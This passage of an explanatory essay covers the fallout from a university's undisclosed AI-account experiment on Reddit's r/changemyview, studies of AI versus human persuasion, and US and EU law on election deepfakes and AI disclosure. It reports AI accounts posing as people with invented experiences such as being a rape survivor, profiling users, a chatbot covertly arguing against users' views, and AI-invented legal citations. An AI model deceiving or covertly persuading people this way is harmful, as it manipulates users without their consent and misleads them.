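The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March, after it had ended. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, but argued that disclosure would have made the study "unfeasible" and that the subject's importance justified breaking the rule. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. They filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to advise against publication. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" in their approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission again.

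The commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning. But the university initially defended publication, telling the moderators that the project "yields important insights" and that the risks, including trauma, were minimal. After the news spread, a spokesperson told 404 Media that the ethics committee had given the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The committee planned to review such studies more strictly in future and to consult online communities beforehand.

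Reddit had already removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service, and it then banned the rest. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Reddit also increased its efforts to verify that users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025). The researchers decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they apologised to the forum and permanently stopped using the data.

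### If people had written the comments

If the university had paid people to write the same comments under the same invented identities, the lack of consent would be just as serious, because the forum's members still wouldn't have agreed to take part in an experiment. In 2014 Facebook faced a similar outcry over a study that secretly altered nearly 700,000 users' news feeds to see how their moods changed, even though people had written the posts. A moderator quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) said the forum is happy to help researchers, especially those who ask first.

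The false identities would also have been a problem if people had written the comments. The moderator cited Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation, which applies to people too. A hired writer who pretended to be a rape survivor to win an argument would probably have caused as much anger, and perhaps more, since a person would understand what they were doing. A person would have taken longer to guess someone's ethnicity from their old comments, but the profiling would have been no less intrusive.

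Human members of the forum may also invent life stories, and pseudonyms make these hard to check. But when a member writes that they work in a shelter for abused women, it may well be true, so readers have some reason to give it weight. Jaidka and Ahmed found that people's arguments on the forum relied more on personal experience, relative to outside sources, than the AI's did. When a language model claims such experience in its own voice, the claim is always false. A forum can therefore ban AI life stories without investigating each one, which it can't do for people's stories. This is a good reason to be stricter about AI-written stories, but not about AI-written arguments that contain no story.

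If people had written the same comments, only the objection to machine authorship would disappear. The moderators call the forum a "decidedly human space". Two readers who commented on Retraction Watch's article disagreed about whether machine authorship matters. One argued that the effect comes from the words, not their source, especially where everyone is pseudonymous. The other wrote that they change their mind online only when they feel they are talking to a person, and would become unpersuadable if AI comments were common. The second reader has the better argument about a forum like this one, because it depends on people spending time on strangers' opinions, and they may not do the same for a program.

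Scale explains little of the anger at this experiment. The accounts posted about 15 comments a day, and the typical comment was 226 words long, an amount two full-time writers could have produced.

Liability explains more, although here it fell on a university rather than a company. The moderators could complain to an ethics commission, and Reddit's lawyers could write to the university. Someone who invented the same stories for fun would have risked little more than a banned account. Perceived authority worked almost in reverse, since the AI accounts gained credibility by posing as people with relevant experience and gained none from being machines.

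### Persuasion per conversation

If AI were much more persuasive than people, that could justify stricter rules even for honest arguments. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 5,198 people. Some watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Others discussed the proposal with a chatbot that argued for it, and a control group watched an unrelated video. On a five-point scale, the chatbot raised support for immigrants' access to such benefits by 0.36 points and the teacher's video raised it by 0.35. Five weeks later, both effects had shrunk to about 0.2. It made no difference whether the chatbot presented itself as an AI or a human.

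In a second experiment, 5,267 people either talked to a newer model or watched a 30-to-60-second campaign advertisement on one of three issues. The advertisements did about as well as the model on one measure and slightly better on the other.

A video can't answer questions, however. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who could. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and winners of major debating championships, and the best could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about something non-political.

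| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI also raised more money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence per person, while the AI increased them by 21 pence.

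The AI's lead seems to come mainly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to replies about as short and slow as the debaters', it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

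The accounts on r/changemyview had no such advantage, because they posted comments of moderate length after a delay, and people there could write as much as they liked. If Hackenburg and colleagues are right about the cause, AI on the forum should do better than an ordinary member but about as well as a practised debater. That makes the AI accounts' sixfold lead over people and high rank among experts, as reported in the draft, harder to believe, although a delta isn't the same as a shift on an opinion scale.

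Most of these effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, found no fading of a chatbot's influence over two weeks. Its 53 participants judged situations such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The chatbot then tried to make their judgments milder if they had rated the behaviour above 5 on a nine-point scale of immorality, and harsher if below. When it tried to make judgments milder, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. When it tried to make them harsher, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and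 to 4.7 two weeks later, though only 26 people had complete data for this part.

When people rate something twice, their extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle, which is also the direction the chatbot was pushing them. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this out as the explanation. But they compared the persuasive chatbot only with a neutral one, so the study can't show that AI changes moral judgments more than a person would. They suggest that AI may have the greater effect, because in earlier research people who had conformed to others' opinions drifted back to their own within about three days. Conforming to a group differs from discussing a case with someone, though, and the effect of a friend's arguments might last just as long as the chatbot's.

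### The cost of persuading one person

A chatbot conversation cost about five cents to run in Chen and colleagues' tests. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their canvassers £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23 if a canvasser held one at a time. But a campaign also has to get people to take part. When Chen and colleagues advertised their chatbot on Meta's platforms, each conversation cost $3.68, nearly all of it for advertising. In a version that offered people a dollar to take part, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 wrote at least two messages.

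They then estimated the cost per person persuaded. A conversation raised longer-term support for the college-fees proposal by about five percentage points, or one extra supporter for every 20 conversations. The estimated cost was $48 to $74, depending on how the campaign finds people, compared with $100 for human persuasion by video.

This comparison depends heavily on how much of a video's effect would survive on YouTube, where people ignore advertisements more easily than in a paid survey. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts to estimate that share. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, and assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect. With the median answer, the video would cost only about $7 per person persuaded, far less than the chatbot. The range of $48 to $74 is therefore weak evidence that AI persuades people more cheaply than an ordinary campaign,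 even though each conversation costs much less than one with a canvasser.

### Persuasion that users don't ask for

A company could try to persuade people through a chatbot they already use, without having to find an audience. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. After four weeks with an ordinary chatbot, some participants unknowingly received a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation at the end moved another group's opinions by 0.36. The researchers estimate that the open conversation would change 21 in 100 people's votes in a referendum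 on the policy, and the hidden version one in 100.

The chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw it mention the subject, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Participants whose earlier conversations offered more chances received over twice as many persuasive messages as those whose conversations offered few, but their opinions didn't shift any more than the others' did.

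The hidden campaign also led participants to see the chatbot as slightly more biased and made them less willing to keep using it or recommend it. But they knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive content, so some may have been more alert than ordinary users.

### Where cheap writing matters

On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and ask strangers to argue against it, so someone running AI accounts can find attentive readers at any time without having to attract them. Two hired writers could do what the Zurich accounts did, but they couldn't answer every post there and on a thousand other forums, as software could for little more than the cost of computing. That scale is a good reason to forbid undisclosed AI accounts on such forums before they become common, even if the 34 Zurich accounts did limited harm.

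But scale doesn't explain why such a rule should apply only to AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle. A television advertisement can repeat one false claim to millions of people, much as copies of a model repeat the same error. Governments have also hired people to post under false names. A rule aimed at scale would restrict anyone who secretly runs many accounts, whether people or AI write the comments, and would still allow a member to draft a single reply with a chatbot.

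Influence by AI is not always harmful. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with chatbots that had no instructions to persuade. The participants' opinions tended to move in the same direction as those of people in earlier deliberative polls, where citizens had read balanced material, questioned experts and talked to one another. The polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which the chatbots didn't. Still, a rule against any AI that changes people's minds would prevent some of the same learning the polls were designed to produce.

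A duty to disclose AI is easier to defend than a ban on AI persuasion. Whatever the law requires, people should be able to choose whether to spend their time arguing with a machine. The moderators of r/changemyview had made that choice for their forum, and the researchers overrode it. Protecting that choice is probably a better reason for disclosure than making AI less persuasive, because in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot that identified itself as AI changed as many minds as the one that posed as human.

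## Election parody laws and the duty to label AI content

In 2024 California passed two laws against deceptive election content, AB 2839 and AB 2655, that combined bans with duties to label. The first person to challenge them, Christopher Kohls, makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan" and had labelled his work voluntarily. On 26 July 2024 he posted "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY", in which an AI imitation of Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it the same day without saying it was a parody, and his post got over 100 million views. Two days later California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote that manipulating a voice in such an ad "should be illegal". He signed both laws on 17 September, and Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

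### AB 2839 and the people who post

AB 2839 forbade anyone to knowingly distribute, with malice, election content that included digitally created or altered audio or video of a candidate doing or saying something they never did or said. The ban covered only content that a reasonable person would take as authentic and that was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances. It began 120 days before an election, and anyone who received the content could sue. Parody was legal only if it carried a label throughout the video in type at least as large as any other text, which would have filled the frame of Kohls's video.

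The law covered any digital fake, including a photograph edited by hand. But it covered only sound and pictures, so a leaflet attributing the same invented words to Harris would have been legal.

Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of AB 2839 in October 2024. On 29 August 2025, he ruled for Kohls and two other plaintiffs, including the satirical website The Babylon Bee. In his *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), he accepted that deepfakes endanger elections and that California has a compelling interest in regulating them. But when a state restricts political speech because of its content, the First Amendment also requires it to use the least restrictive means available, and he found that California had not.

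AB 2839 punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, which Mendez considered viewpoint discrimination. It also went beyond defamation and fraud, the usual exceptions for harmful falsehoods, because it required no proof of actual harm. He thought California could have relied on existing laws against defamation and invasion of privacy, limited the ban to false statements about matters such as when and where to vote, or paid for public education. He also found the compulsory label unconstitutional because it forced satirists to add a message that "would kill the joke".

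Mendez also found the law too vague, because whether a fake video of a candidate promising open borders helps or harms her depends on who is watching. When he asked California's lawyer whether the law covered the Harris video that had prompted it, the lawyer took no position.

Mendez's weakest argument is probably the one about fact-checking. He cited an expert's evidence that Community Notes and Grok were already correcting falsehoods on a large scale. Only weeks earlier, Grok had praised Hitler, and CCDH and JCPA had found very few notes on Holocaust denial. But California had to prove that the alternatives to its law would fail, and Mendez found no substantial evidence that they would.

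The final order protects only the three plaintiffs from enforcement of California's AB 2839, but Mendez's reasons would apply to almost any other defendant.

### AB 2655 and the platforms

AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove some deceptive election content, label other content and give users a way to report it. Mendez ruled against it on a different ground. His *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (20 August 2025) holds that it conflicts with Section 230, which shields services that host other people's posts, so he didn't decide whether it also violated the First Amendment.

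This ruling has little to do with AI, since Section 230 would have been just as much of an obstacle if California had required platforms to take down deceptive drawings. The order protects X and the video site Rumble, and California separately agreed not to enforce the law against other online services.

California appealed on 19 September 2025. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that the state asked the Ninth Circuit in January 2026 to revive AB 2655. The challengers replied in March, arguing in Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026) that the law would violate the First Amendment even without Section 230. The issues they list all concern AB 2655, so the appeal doesn't seem to challenge the ruling on AB 2839. The Ninth Circuit doesn't appear to have decided the case yet.

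### Cartoons, fake advertisements and campaign lies

Mendez compared Kohls's video with older satire in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). He called online posts "the newspaper advertisements and political cartoons of today" and quoted the Supreme Court's remark that American satire goes back to an early cartoon of George Washington as an ass.

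The quotation comes from *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), an even closer comparison. *Hustler* had printed a fake advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described having drunken sex with his mother. Like Kohls, the magazine invented words for a public figure and labelled the result a parody, though in small print. Falwell sued and lost in the Supreme Court. A person can therefore invent outrageous quotes for a politician in print, and Mendez saw no reason to treat a synthetic voice differently.

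The comparison is imperfect because the jury in Falwell's case found that nobody could reasonably take the advertisement as fact, whereas Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones. So *Hustler* is a better guide to Kohls's labelled video than to Musk's unlabelled repost.

Mendez also relied on *New York Times v. Sullivan* for the principle that even deliberate lies about the government are protected. That principle covers the government as an institution, but an individual official can still sue over a deliberate lie that damages their reputation. People who lie about candidates are therefore protected from most advance bans, but the person they harm may be able to sue them afterwards. Mendez left the makers of AI videos in the same position.

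Courts have also been hostile to laws against ordinary campaign lies. In 2014 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down a Minnesota law that made it a crime to lie about a ballot question. Mendez cited a 2023 ruling against a North Carolina law on "derogatory reports" about candidates. By that standard, he didn't treat AI speech more favourably than human speech.

Judge Shanlyn Park reached a similar result in Hawaii in January 2026. The state's law allowed deceptive election media that carried a disclaimer, but a video had to show the disclaimer throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text on screen. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), the state's expert argued that deepfakes are realistic and memorable, and spread too fast to correct. The plaintiffs' expert answered that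 the same is true of written misinformation. Park found that fact-checking and education were less restrictive alternatives.

### Minnesota's law remains in force

Minnesota's 2023 law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake without the depicted person's consent shortly before an election, with intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result. A state or local candidate who breaks it also forfeits their office or nomination. A fake counts as a deepfake only if it depends mainly on technology, not on another person's skill at impersonation. An impressionist who recorded a convincing Harris speech would be outside the law, while someone who made the same recording with AI could be prosecuted. Of the election laws discussed here, this one distinguishes most directly between human and AI impersonation.

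Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a Minnesota legislator who had shared Musk's unlabelled post. On 9 February 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the ruling at length. The court found that Kohls had no standing, meaning no injury that entitled him to sue, because a video labelled as parody isn't a deepfake under the law. Franson, who had voted for the law, had standing but had waited 16 months to sue.

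The judges did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Under their reading, a creator can avoid prosecution by using an ordinary parody label, so the ban works partly as a disclosure rule, and a much milder one than California's.

X sued separately. FindLaw explains that Minnesota can prosecute users who spread deepfakes but not the platform itself, and in December 2025 a federal judge ruled that X lacked standing for its Section 230 claim. X hadn't shown that it ever had the guilty state of mind the law requires, according to the ruling, quoted in Goldman's *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet* (2025). An earlier order had put X's constitutional claims on hold (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), the Eighth Circuit has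 since refused to rehear Kohls and Franson's case, which is waiting for possible coordination with X's.

To defend the law, Minnesota submitted a statement from Jeff Hancock, a professor who studies deception, arguing that free debate can't counteract deepfakes. ChatGPT had invented some of the statement's citations, and the judge excluded the whole statement.

Minnesota has had more success with a law against AI tools that undress people in photographs. xAI sued five days before the law took effect in August 2026, and a judge refused to block it. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes the judge's view that xAI would have acted sooner if it had genuinely feared irreparable harm. That decision, like Franson's, was based on the plaintiff's delay. But a guest on MPR News (2026) thought a law on intimate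 images would be easier to defend than California's rules on political speech. The people in those images are also victims in a way that politicians in parodies usually aren't.

### Rules that require disclosure

People have no general duty to disclose that they are human. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court upheld the right to hand out political leaflets anonymously. But several newer rules require companies or users to disclose their use of AI.

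| Rule | What it requires | The closest human case |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, chatbots | The maker must design the chatbot so that people know it is AI, unless that is obvious | A call-centre employee need not mention being human |
| EU AI Act, generated content | The maker of the tool must add a machine-readable mark to text, images, audio and video | A writer or photographer need not mark their work |
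| EU AI Act, deepfakes | Whoever uses the tool professionally must disclose that the content is artificial | An impressionist has no such duty under the Act |
| EU AI Act, text on matters of public interest | The publisher must disclose AI authorship, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility | A newspaper need not disclose a ghostwriter |
| California's SB 243, companion chatbots | The operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable user could mistake it for a person | A pen friend has no such duty |
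| US robocall rules | The caller generally needs consent and must identify who is responsible for the call | The same rules apply to a recorded human voice |

The European duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act and have applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment gave makers of tools already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. Tools don't need to mark their output if they only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input.

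Article 50 restricts art and satire less than AB 2839 did. The creator of an obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work must still disclose a deepfake, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Kohls's title and his note that sounds or visuals had been "significantly edited or digitally generated" would probably be enough. The Act doesn't require people to disclose deepfakes they make purely for private, non-professional purposes.

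The exception for text under editorial responsibility brings the rules for AI writing closer to those for human writing. A newspaper that checks an AI-written article and takes responsibility for it can publish it without a label, just as it could publish a freelancer's. The Act is stricter about pictures and sound, where an editor's approval doesn't remove the duty to disclose a deepfake.

SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, also requires operators to remind users they know are children, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which gives companies a reason to comply even if the state never takes them to court.

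The American rule on AI robocalls comes from a 1991 federal law that restricts calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice". On 8 February 2024, weeks after calls imitating Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that "artificial" includes voices made with AI. The ruling treats an AI voice like a recording of a person, and both are restricted more than a live caller. The commission fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million under rules against faking a caller's number, which would also have applied if he had hired an impressionist.

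### Why disclosure does better in American courts

Unlike a ban, a label leaves the content available. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on what corporations could spend on political advertising but upheld a requirement that advertisements state who paid for them. Judges also tend to think the remedy for false speech is more speech, and a label adds information.

Courts are most tolerant of laws that require a company to state a plain fact about what it sells. A 1985 Supreme Court decision on lawyers' advertisements lets the government require such factual, uncontroversial information if the burden isn't excessive. A notice that a companion chatbot is not a person seems to fit this rule well. A district court refused xAI's request to block a California law that makes AI companies disclose what they trained their models on, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ.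 AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision.

But a state can't save a speech restriction just by calling it disclosure. California's parody label failed because it interfered with the message and took up too much of the screen. Hawaii's law allowed the content if it carried a disclaimer, but it still failed because the judge found less restrictive alternatives and thought the law too vague. The Ninth Circuit also ruled against a California law that required social networks to report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*. Defining those categories is much more controversial than stating whether a voice is synthetic.

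Mendez wrote in 2024 that a narrow enough labelling rule could be constitutional. At first he left in force the part of AB 2839 that required a spoken notice at the start and end of an audio recording and every two minutes in between. He struck it down in 2025 because it applied only to candidates who made fakes of themselves, and California couldn't explain why their recordings needed a notice more than other people's did.

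### What labels do to belief

Labelling content as AI-generated can make people doubt it even when it is true. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi describe two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Participants seemed to assume that AI had written the labelled headlines without human supervision.

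Suppose that 80 of 100 labelled headlines are true, and that a reader would believe all 100 without the label but rejects one in 20 because of it, true and false alike. The label then prevents one false belief and four true ones. Labelling how something was made is therefore a poor substitute for labelling whether it is false.

Labels help more when the content is misleading. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested several labels for misleading AI-generated images on 7,579 Americans. Every label reduced belief in the claims accompanying the images. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share the post or engage with it in other ways. Because all the images were misleading, these experiments can't show how the labels would affect honest ones.

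In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a fabricated confession to wrongdoing. Some participants relied on it when judging the person's guilt even though they had received a specific warning that it was fake and believed the warning. This supports the legislators' fear that a label may not protect a candidate from a convincing fake.

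Labeling an argument as AI-written also seems to do little to make it less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policy and told some that an AI had written them and others that a human expert had. Most believed what they were told, but the messages were about equally persuasive either way. Chen and colleagues found the same for their chatbot. Readers can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it, but usually have to take a headline on trust.

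Labels may also make unlabelled content more believable. In a 2020 study of ordinary fact-checking warnings, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried a warning, people rated the false headlines without one as more accurate than they did when there were no warnings. If honest creators label their AI videos and deceivers don't, viewers may trust the deceivers more. The European machine-readable marks could help because the person who posts the video doesn't have to add them, but someone who wants to deceive can use a tool that leaves them out.

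### The standard the judges refused

The legislators wanted a stricter standard mainly because they feared that fake recordings would spread too fast to correct and that voters would treat them as proof. Mendez accepted that the danger was real, but he didn't think it justified rules that a newspaper or cartoonist would not face.

Intent made little difference to the outcome of AB 2839, which failed in court even though it applied only to people who acted knowingly and with malice. Corporate liability doesn't explain the law either, because the law targeted the people who posted the videos, not the companies whose AI tools they used.

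Mendez also treated Kohls as a satirist using a new tool, because Kohls had chosen to make the video and published it on his own accounts. The ruling protected his speech rather than a machine's, so it offers little guidance on whether a state could restrict what a chatbot writes on its own.

Legislators who still want a law against election deepfakes would probably do best to start with one of Mendez's own suggestions, a ban on false statements about when, where and how to vote. Such a law would not need to single out AI, because a false polling date can keep someone from voting whether it comes on a leaflet or in a cloned voice.
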